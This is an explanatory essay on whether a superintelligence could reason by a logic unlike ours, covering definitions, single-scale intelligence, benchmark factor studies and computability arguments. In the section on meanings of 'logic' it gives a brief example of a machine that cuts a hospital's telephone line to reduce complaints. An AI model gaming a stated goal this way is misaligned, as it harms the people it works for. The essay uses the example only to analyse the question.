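# Could a superintelligence reason by a logic fundamentally different from ours?

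## What the question asks

The question is whether a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person, would think the way people do, only faster, or in some way that no person could follow. It belongs to the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) and draws on logic, the psychology of reasoning and, more recently, what researchers find when they look inside AI systems. People who build AI also discuss the question. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an essay on advanced AI titled *An Alien Mind*.

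Two words in the question need fixing before anyone can answer it. One is "superintelligence" and the other, which causes more trouble, is "logic".

### What counts as a superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing, described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the usual modern definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human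 cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

The phrase "virtually all" excludes systems like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, which could beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Writers also differ on whom a superintelligence must outperform. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher standard, a system more capable than large organisations of people. A machine could meet Good's standard without meeting this one, since a big laboratory already does things that none of its members could do alone.

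All of these definitions concern what the machine can achieve. How it gets there they leave open, and consciousness appears in none of them.

Bostrom went on to distinguish three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions word for word. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's example is a brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage, in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This is consistent with the stated speed, since five hours at that rate contain about five years and eight months of thinking. At a million times human speed,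 one working day contains roughly a thousand years of thinking. The emulation still thinks the same way a human does but has much more time to do it.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current system across many general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes companies and academic fields as familiar collectives of this type, though they aren't capable enough to be superintelligences.

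A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares the difference to that between people and other animals. The idea is that a dog would not arrive at algebra even in ten thousand years, because its limitation isn't a lack of time. The reading-group guide describes the quality form as able to do intellectual tasks that people cannot do "in practice", which leaves open that a person with unlimited paper and patience might, in principle, work through the same steps by hand. One of the main disputes about the subject is whether that possibility means the difference in quality is really a difference in speed.

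The guide also uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It treats collective intelligence as mostly a means to the other two kinds of improvement, so the main contrast is between speed and quality. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) similarly distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

A speed superintelligence reasons like a person by definition, so the open question is whether a quality superintelligence is possible and, if so, what would make it superior. Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a first superintelligence that was only fast might later design one of a different form.

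### Four meanings of "a different logic"

In ordinary speech, "logic" can mean the contents of a logic textbook, the way somebody's mind works, or the priorities behind a decision ("the logic of the market"). Discussions of alien machine logic shift between at least four meanings, and a game of chess can show how they differ.

Suppose two chess players face the same position on separate boards. Each can move a knight to a square where it attacks the enemy king and queen at once and no piece can capture it. The king has to move, and the knight then takes the queen. Both players make the knight move. An onlooker cannot tell from this whether they think alike.

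They might differ in their **laws of logic**, the rules that fix which conclusions follow from which premises, whoever is reasoning. The standard example is an inference that logicians call modus ponens:

- If the king is in check, the player must answer the check.
- The king is in check.
- So the player must answer the check.

The pattern "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" is valid, which means that no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. P and Q can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. On the textbook reading, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so the first premise rules out that combination. The second premise rules out the two combinations in which P is false. Q is true in the only combination left.

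An argument's validity depends on its pattern, not on whether its premises are true. "If the moon is made of cheese, mice live there; the moon is made of cheese; so mice live there" is valid despite its absurd premise. "If it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it has rained" looks similar but is invalid, because a burst water main could also have made the street wet.

A player with different laws of logic would understand and accept both premises about the check, yet deny that the conclusion follows. That is far stranger than the mistake of a tired player who overlooks the check. The tired player has reasoned badly by the usual laws and will admit it when someone points at the board.

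The players might instead differ in their **reasoning procedures**, the steps a mind or machine takes to get from a question to an answer. One is a club player who has seen hundreds of such double attacks, spots this one within a second and checks two or three replies. The other is a conventional chess program, which generates the legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, then scores the millions of resulting positions and picks the move with the best outcome. Modus ponens holds for both players, even though their procedures have very little in common.

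Or they might differ in their **concepts**, the distinctions a mind can represent and reason with. The club player sees a "fork" and an "exposed king". Suppose the other player sorts positions by some feature that no human player has noticed. That player could look ahead in the same way as the club player and obey the same laws of logic, yet be unable to explain the move in terms a grandmaster would understand.

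Finally, they might differ in their **goals**. One wants to win, while the other wants to catch a train and thinks that taking the queen will end the game soonest. They share every law, step and concept, and they make the same move. Their behavior differs ten moves later, when their opponents offer a draw and only the player with the train to catch accepts.

People often mistake a difference in goals for a difference in laws, procedures or concepts. Suppose a hospital tells a machine to reduce the number of complaints the hospital receives, and the machine disconnects the telephone. The reasoning is easy to follow, since without calls there are no complaints. The fault is in the goal, though observers would call this alien logic. Goals are logically independent of laws, procedures and concepts, so a machine could reason exactly as people do and want something no person has ever wanted, or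 have wholly foreign concepts and want just what its makers want.

Bostrom defends a related claim about ability, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his argument, describes cognitive abilities as largely independent of a system's final goals and not determining them. Philosophers disagree about how much room "largely" leaves for exceptions. Whatever the answer, having strange goals does not mean the same thing as reasoning strangely, so evidence that a machine has strange goals does not by itself show that it reasons strangely.

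### Neural networks, language models and chains of thought

Programmers write out the steps a conventional chess program follows, so anyone can learn its procedure by reading the code. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which have no such written procedure. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer.

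Training starts from weights that are more or less random. The computer feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the example is a stretch of text and the correct output is the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Pachocki describes the result as "grown more than designed". Engineers choose the training method and the data, but nobody picks the concepts the network learns or writes out its procedure. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether either resembles the human version.

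A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works towards an answer, may show part of its procedure. Pachocki says OpenAI tries to reward the outcome of this reasoning without grading the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He adds that models are also becoming much smarter without writing any reasoning down, so the chain of thought may show only some of what a model does.

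### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that a system has general intelligence to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. Consciousness is harder to define, partly because the word has two uses, which the philosopher Ned Block separated in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. When someone touches a hot stove, the felt pain is phenomenal consciousness, while access consciousness is the availability of the information that the hand is burning, which lets the person pull the hand away, mention the burn and draw conclusions about the stove. Intelligence does not obviously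 require any experience. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and they cite the leading chess programs as examples of goal-directed systems that lack consciousness. The example assumes that chess programs have no experiences, which few people doubt and nobody can strictly prove. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) likewise lists general intelligence without self-awareness and self-awareness without general intelligence as separate kinds of possible mind, though self-awareness, a mind's grasp of itself, is distinct from both kinds of consciousness.

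### Three positions

One view is that a superintelligence would be like us but faster. People can already follow any argument if someone breaks it into small enough steps, so a machine could add only speed, memory and stamina.

Others hold that a superintelligence's thought could differ from ours in kind. They point out that human thought differs from a dog's in more than speed, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if such differences stopped at human beings. They can also argue that neural networks come about in a very different way from human minds.

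A third group holds that nobody can know the answer until someone understands consciousness. Every reasoner whose thinking anyone knows from the inside is conscious. If experience contributes to how people reason, a machine with no experience, or a different kind, might reason in ways that nobody can now describe. But if experience contributes nothing to reasoning, the question could be answered without understanding consciousness.

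These positions conflict only when they concern the same meaning of "logic". Someone can consistently expect a superintelligence to keep the laws of logic, follow procedures no human follows and use some concepts no human has. Good thought the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that man would probably build it "in his own image". Other machines would build its successors, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He did not specify whether he meant principles of engineering or of thought.

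## Whether intelligence is a single scale

The phrases "like us but faster" and "as far above us as we are above dogs" both suggest that minds can be ranked on a single scale. If so, a superintelligence simply ranks higher than we do, and there may be little more to say about how it thinks. But if speed, memory and ways of reasoning can vary separately, anyone who calls a machine smarter than people has to explain what "smarter" means without relying on a single score.

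### The case against a ladder

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against the idea that intelligence is a single scale. He criticized a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that runs from a small animal to a genius, as if intelligence were loudness that someone could keep turning up. Kelly compared it to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every species alive today comes from an equally long line of successful reproducers, going back about three billion years. He thought evolution was better drawn as a disk, with the first organisms in the middle and all living species, including cockroaches and people, around the rim.

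Kelly then proposed a test. If intelligence has one dimension, we should be able to rank any group of animals from least to most intelligent. He named eight, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but no scientific evidence supports any ranking of them. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thought the same was true of machines, since a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that AI is better described as different from us.

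The animal test shows that nobody has a scale for these animals, but it leaves open whether anyone could build one. Kelly allows that the animals might share some general intelligence that no one knows how to measure.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue for the stronger claim that any such scale would be arbitrary. They judge intelligence by the goals a system can reach in different environments. Every system does well at some goals in some environments and badly elsewhere. Most human plans would fail in the deep sea, for example, and nobody calculates a hundred digits of pi in their head. To combine all this into one number, somebody has to choose which goals and environments to include and how much each should count. There are a great many of them, and nobody has a definitive list or a principled way to weight them. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they write, there will always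 be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same measure of intelligence as solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out omits a large part of what brains do, but if it is included, the ranking depends on how much weight it gets.

This argument assumes that abilities don't all rise and fall together. If they did, every sensible set of weights would give nearly the same ranking, and the choice between Model X and Model Y would hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise this, and say that a single scale discards a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak.

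Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some tasks and falls far below them at others. Her examples are chatbots that were trained on more text than anyone could read but still struggled with counting. Schneider distinguishes two kinds of general intelligence. The loose kind is the ability to handle many kinds of task flexibly, while strict AGI (artificial general intelligence) behaves like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A chatbot would have to get worse at some things to qualify as strict AGI. So AI need not pass through a humanlike stage on the way to something greater, and people waiting for that stage as a warning may never see it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence" for a mind whose pattern of strengths and failures is unlike the human one,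 partly because many autistic people object to the stereotype behind "savant".

### When one mind can still beat another

Suppose there are only two abilities to test. Candidate A scores 9 on the first and 2 on the second, B scores 4 and 6, and C scores 10 and 7.

| | First ability | Second ability | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
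| B | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Two abilities are enough to produce Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem. With equal weights, A ranks above B, but with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B ranks above A. The order flips when the first ability has four ninths of the weight, and the scores provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

C scores higher than A and B on both abilities, so it ranks first under any positive weights. It would still rank first if either test awarded marks differently, provided that better performances still got higher marks. We can therefore call C smarter than A without any scale, but calling A smarter than B has no clear meaning until someone chooses the weights.

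*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to show that one person can be far better than another at something that takes several different skills. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, and every center fielder in the major leagues is far better at the job than the blogger because each is far better at every one of these skills. The post adds that superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's claims about the variety of minds are true, since it only has to outperform us. If intelligence has many dimensions, machines would overtake people in one dimension after another rather than all at once.

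One reader objected in the comments that everyone knows the component skills of center fielding, and asked whether anyone understands those of intelligence equally well. The objection is fair, because although comparing C with A requires no weights, it does require a list of abilities, and a longer list might include one at which A is better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this to happen with AI. They think people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack as long as machines have a different architecture from ours, so they consider savant systems much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at virtually everything. This forecast does not follow from the argument about weights.

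### A measure that covers every environment

One way to avoid an arbitrary list is to include everything. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that does so:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a card game or a simulated stock market.
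- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts for 1/1024 and one that needs 11 bits counts for 1/2048.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the results for all environments that a computer could run.

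An agent scores highly if it earns a lot of reward across many environments, with simple ones counting most. This measure seems to avoid Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, because nobody has to choose the list of environments, and each one's weight follows from its complexity.

The problem with K is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the measure needs a reference machine with a fixed language. We can treat the two abilities of A and B as two environments and divide the scores by ten to get rewards. If the reference machine needs 3 bits for the first environment and 5 for the second, A gets 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and B gets about 0.069. If we instead use a machine whose language has a built-in command for the second environment, so that the lengths are 5 and 3, A gets about 0.053 and B about 0.088. B then ranks as more intelligent than A, although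 neither agent has changed.

A standard theorem says that the lengths two reference machines give can differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. For many purposes this constant is harmless, but here it is in an exponent, so a 100-bit translator allows the weight of an environment to change by a factor of 2^100, about a million trillion trillion. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter, one of the measure's inventors, showed that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring any computable agent close to the maximum score. They concluded that the ranking is relative to the machine. How Model X ranks against Model Y can therefore depend on the choice of programming language.

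Covering every environment also removes the clear case of C. If two programs ever act differently in the same situation, somebody can write an environment that rewards either action and punishes the other, so neither program beats the other everywhere. "Better at everything" therefore makes sense only for a limited set of tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence limits the tasks to "domains of interest", which leaves people to decide which domains interest them.

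### LeCun and Hassabis on "general intelligence"

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument in December 2025 between two of the best-known people in AI about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves.

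Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

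LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reserve "universal intelligence" for Legg and Hutter's idea of acting well in all computable environments, and they take Hassabis to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They deny that people have either. They argue that even if a brain could in principle run any computation, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen counts as good at chess only in comparison with other humans, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

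Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than they seem to, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, and LeCun is describing what it manages in one lifetime. Both could be right. Neither position provides a scale of intelligence, because a system either has the ability Hassabis describes or lacks it, and LeCun's specialised minds each have their own mix of strengths. But Hassabis's claim bears on the view that a superintelligence would be like us but faster. If people can already learn anything computable, time and memory might be all that a machine could add.

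### The common factor in test scores

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a single hidden factor, g, to explain this. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, quote a definition of g as the "shared variance across a set of intercorrelating cognitive tasks". Chilson and Schwitzgebel side instead with the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that different intellectual skills are only weakly correlated. The two camps partly have different skills in mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to count vision, grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues, while IQ-style tests consist mostly of verbal and visual puzzles.

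AI researchers now run the same kind of analysis on AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) instead of the mental tests. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median agreement between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for benchmarks from the same one (0.79).

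The usual next step is to look for a weighted sum of the benchmarks, called a component, that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible. If twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, the best component would account for about one twelfth of the variance, or 8%. If every pair had a correlation of 0.775, it would account for 79%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for the most advanced models, finds that one component accounts for 79.4% of the variance and that no further component is larger than chance alone would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 language models and ten benchmarks.

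Other analyses have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) and one by Ilić and Gignac that settled on two. Burnell's three factors were correlated, so a common factor could still underlie them. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting counts partly to changes in the set of models tested.

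Epoch AI's own index places every model on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model m gets a capability C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. With a slope of 1, an advantage of one unit raises this to 73% and an advantage of two units to 88%. A computer then searches for the values that best fit the known scores, which in this case were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version of the index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

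Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number could capture what a model can do, though they acknowledge that one number isn't enough. Even so, it predicts benchmark scores quite well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 40 known scores. It also predicted the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people, which was not part of the benchmark data. An arbitrary mixture would be unlikely to predict that.

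The prediction errors follow a pattern, though. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* then analyzed the index's data. One component accounted for about half of the variance, less than in the studies above. A second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same strength in programming, but the gap in mathematics seemed to be closing.

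The choice of weights still matters for current AI models, though less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument might suggest. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* lets readers recalculate a model's index from only the programming or only the mathematics benchmarks, and the values change when they do. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models can get low values on the general index despite being very capable in their own field.

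### What a common factor shows about the inside of a mind

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat a long-standing criticism of inferring a single mechanism from a single strong factor. Factor analysis can show that one common cause would explain the scores, but it cannot rule out other causes that would produce the same scores.

Benchmark scores can show a strong general factor even when there is no general ability behind them. If there are ten unrelated skills and each benchmark draws equally on six of them, any two benchmarks must share at least two skills, and on average they share 3.6. Their scores will therefore have a correlation of at least 0.33 and typically about 0.6, which would lead an analyst to find a strong general factor.

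In AI models, part of the common factor may also reflect how much computing hardware and data a developer could afford, since bigger models tend to be better at most things. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's size. Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness gives two possible explanations for why scores rise together. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent explanation in the Claude models, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

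Even proof that intelligence is a single scale would not show how an intelligent system reasons. If a range of cars were tested for acceleration, top speed and hill climbing, one factor, something like power-to-weight ratio, would probably account for most of the differences. A petrol car and an electric car that performed alike would score alike on that factor, so the score could not show which one burns fuel and which runs on a battery.

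A factor also describes only the group whose scores produced it. Epoch AI's index reflects how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human test-takers to the data, and a single scale no longer fits. Most people get nearly perfect marks on abstract visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, and no single index can rank people above these models on puzzles and below them on science. On the hardest part of GPQA, skilled people without specialist training scored 22%, slightly below chance, while domain experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%.

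The group therefore fitted four scales, which predicted held-out scores much better than one did. At the end of August 2026, the leading models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists at long practical tasks, and still below human experts on abstract puzzles. The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests that nobody had given to the newest models, so it provides little evidence about them. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the fit needed strong assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models scored lower than the average person on the puzzles. The exact number of scales is therefore uncertain, but the mismatch between people and models is much better supported because it is visible in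 the raw scores.

This affects what "smarter than humans" means. A single ranking is a decent approximation for comparing AI models with each other, but a poor one for comparing them with people, which is the comparison superintelligence involves. On these results, no model was yet in the position of C. In most of the runs, models would pass the strongest individual human performers on the puzzles by mid-2028 if recent trends continued unchanged. A machine could then be better than people at everything on the list, even though no single scale had ever fitted both.

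### From "no single scale" to "faster but human"

If intelligence isn't a single quantity, a superintelligence could simply be a faster version of us. Speed would be one property among many, and a machine could have far more of it while reasoning just as people do. Bostrom's brain emulation is such a machine. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a single scale may wrongly assume that a mind far above ours must differ from ours in every respect.

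But the argument shows only that such a machine is possible. The same premise also allows machines, fast or slow, that reason in no human way. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of his essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly lists more than twenty kinds of mind that might exceed ours in some respect. The list starts with a mind like a human one, "just faster in answering", which he calls the easiest to imagine, and ends with a quantum-computing mind "whose logic is not understandable to us". Denying that intelligence is a single scale gives no reason to expect one of these minds rather than another.

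Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish outward familiarity, acting as people do, from inward familiarity, doing so by the same mechanisms. They argue that AI has a different architecture from the brain, runs on different material, did not evolve under the pressures that shaped animals, and gets its goals from its makers, so they expect its methods to be alien to our own way of thinking. As an illustration, they cite image-recognition systems that misread pictures after changes no person can see.

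Their expectation could well be right, but it rests on these further facts about machines, not on the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. Of these facts, the source of a system's goals has no direct bearing on how it reasons. The difference in architecture is more relevant, but two different architectures can sometimes carry out the same procedure, as when a person and a pocket calculator both add a column of figures by carrying the tens.

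An odd pattern of abilities is also weak evidence of a different way of reasoning. A person who could recall every page on the web would have very unusual strengths but might still reason from those pages exactly as other people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also give little weight to the fact that language models learn mostly from text written by people, which suggests similar reasoning. A network that has to predict human writing might pick up human ways of reasoning, or it might find some other way to produce the same words.

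## The case that a superintelligence would think as we do, only faster

People who expect a superintelligence to think as we do base their case on the speed of computers, the theory of computation, or the human writing that language models learn from. These arguments are independent and support somewhat different conclusions.

### A human mind on faster hardware

Suppose engineers emulate a mathematician's brain and run the copy a million times faster than a living brain. Andrew Wiles spent roughly seven years on his proof of Fermat's last theorem. At the copy's speed, seven years of work would take less than four minutes. The copy could take every step Wiles took, including the false starts, and someone who got the proof back within minutes might still think the machine had some inhuman way of doing mathematics.

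The copy starts out with the same laws of logic, procedures, concepts and goals as the mathematician, so superhuman results alone don't show that a mind reasons differently from ours. The copy would gain more in some fields than in others, because the rest of the world doesn't speed up with it. A laboratory test that takes a day would seem to it to last about 2,700 years, so it could advance quickly in mathematics but would spend most of its time in biology waiting for results.

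One objection is that a thought experiment shows what is possible, not what anybody will build. No one has emulated a human brain, and today's leading AI systems are not attempts to do so. Even the possibility of emulating one is unproven. The physicist David Deutsch thinks a computer could simulate a brain, but he said in Dwarkesh Patel's 2022 podcast interview *David Deutsch* that nobody can prove this until someone does it or has a design that provably works. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, warned that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one, and he counted uploading brains among these distant goals.

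This objection doesn't defeat the speed argument, which is meant only to refute the claim that a mind far above ours must think differently from us. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and a sped-up emulation of a human mind would be one, if emulation is possible at all. We need a different argument to predict how real machines will think.

### The Church–Turing thesis

The argument from computation is more ambitious. It concludes that no possible mind could differ from ours in anything but speed and memory, and it starts from work that Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church published in 1936. Both wanted an exact account of what people can work out by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives the conditions for such an "effective" method:

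- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- It produces the right result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a slip.
- A person could carry it out with nothing but paper and pencil.
- It requires no insight or ingenuity.

Long multiplication is an example. Turing made the idea exact with an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, which has a paper tape divided into squares and a finite table of rules. The machine looks at one square at a time. Depending on the symbol there and its internal state, it writes a symbol, moves one square left or right and goes into its next state.

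Suppose such a machine has to add one to a binary number, starting at the last digit. If it reads a 1, the machine writes a 0 in its place and moves one square to the left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve). More complicated tasks need longer tables, but Turing showed that one machine, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of the other's rules. This is also why a modern computer can run many different programs.

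According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Turing thought all arguments for it were ultimately appeals to intuition, because "effective" is an informal notion, though some logicians now believe they can prove it. The evidence is strong either way. Church's definition of "effective" looked nothing like Turing's, and other people proposed several more, but all of them cover exactly the same functions.

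The converse of the thesis, that a person can follow any program a Turing machine can run, matters more for the question of superintelligence. It holds because a Turing machine's program is a list of instructions that take no insight to follow. AI models run on ordinary computer chips, which can't compute anything that a Turing machine with enough tape couldn't. A person with enough paper and time could therefore, in principle, reproduce every step of a model's reasoning.

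These arguments don't cover every conceivable machine. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a physical version of the thesis that says a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes this as a completely different claim from Turing's, and whether it is true remains open. One imaginary machine completes each step in half the time of the one before, so it finishes infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first and could solve problems that no Turing machine can. Such a machine involves no contradiction, but nobody knows whether physics allows any machine to exceed Turing's limits. This uncertainty doesn't affect AI on ordinary chips, but it does affect any argument that assumes a computer can simulate a brain.

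### Aaronson's ceiling

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson accepted that superintelligent AI was compatible with the laws of physics, but he found it hard to believe that such beings would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He compared this idea to the mistake of expecting some machine to surpass a Turing machine by as much as a Turing machine surpasses a finite automaton. A Turing machine can easily check whether opening and closing brackets match in a row of any length, but a finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on, so beyond a certain length it runs out of states to count with. Aaronson pointed out that above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and only their speeds differ. If a superintelligence is a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than ours, he wrote, "we could only understand history by playing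 it in extreme slow motion".

The encyclopedia's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) notes that a supercomputer can do in minutes what would take a laptop decades, while a calculator can't do some things a laptop can, even in principle. On Aaronson's view, the difference between us and a superintelligence is like the difference between the laptop and the supercomputer.

Every real computer and every brain has finite memory, so each is strictly a finite automaton. But people can write things down and follow written instructions, so they can add memory when their own runs out. Dogs can't do this, which is a good reason to doubt that the gap between a superintelligence and us would be like the gap between us and dogs.

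Still, the ceiling limits which results a machine can compute, not how it computes them. One laptop can run a chess program and a spelling checker, which have hardly any steps in common. A clerk who works through the chess program by hand follows the program's procedure, which may be nothing like how she plays chess herself. Aaronson's argument therefore gives us reason to think that people could in principle reproduce a superintelligence's reasoning, but not that the superintelligence would reason as people do.

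### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch goes further in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply more of both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no amount of such help would be enough, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch considers believing that no better than believing in the supernatural.

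Rees could answer that other minds might have special hardware for concepts that we can't form. Deutsch discussed this possibility with Patel. Suppose that love or mathematical insight depends on a particular part of the brain, and that someone is born without it. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could take its place and give the person the missing ability. Special hardware is thus just another computer, which people could add to themselves.

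But in the same interview Deutsch said that apes could probably be given a fully human intellect too. This would require intricate changes to an ape's neurons, but he guessed that the ape's smaller memory would not prevent it. If so, ape and human brains already have the same range as hardware, and an ape differs from a physicist mostly in its program. A superintelligence could then differ from us as much as we differ from apes without having any hardware that we couldn't match. Deutsch's case therefore depends on his claim that no program could explain more than a human mind can.

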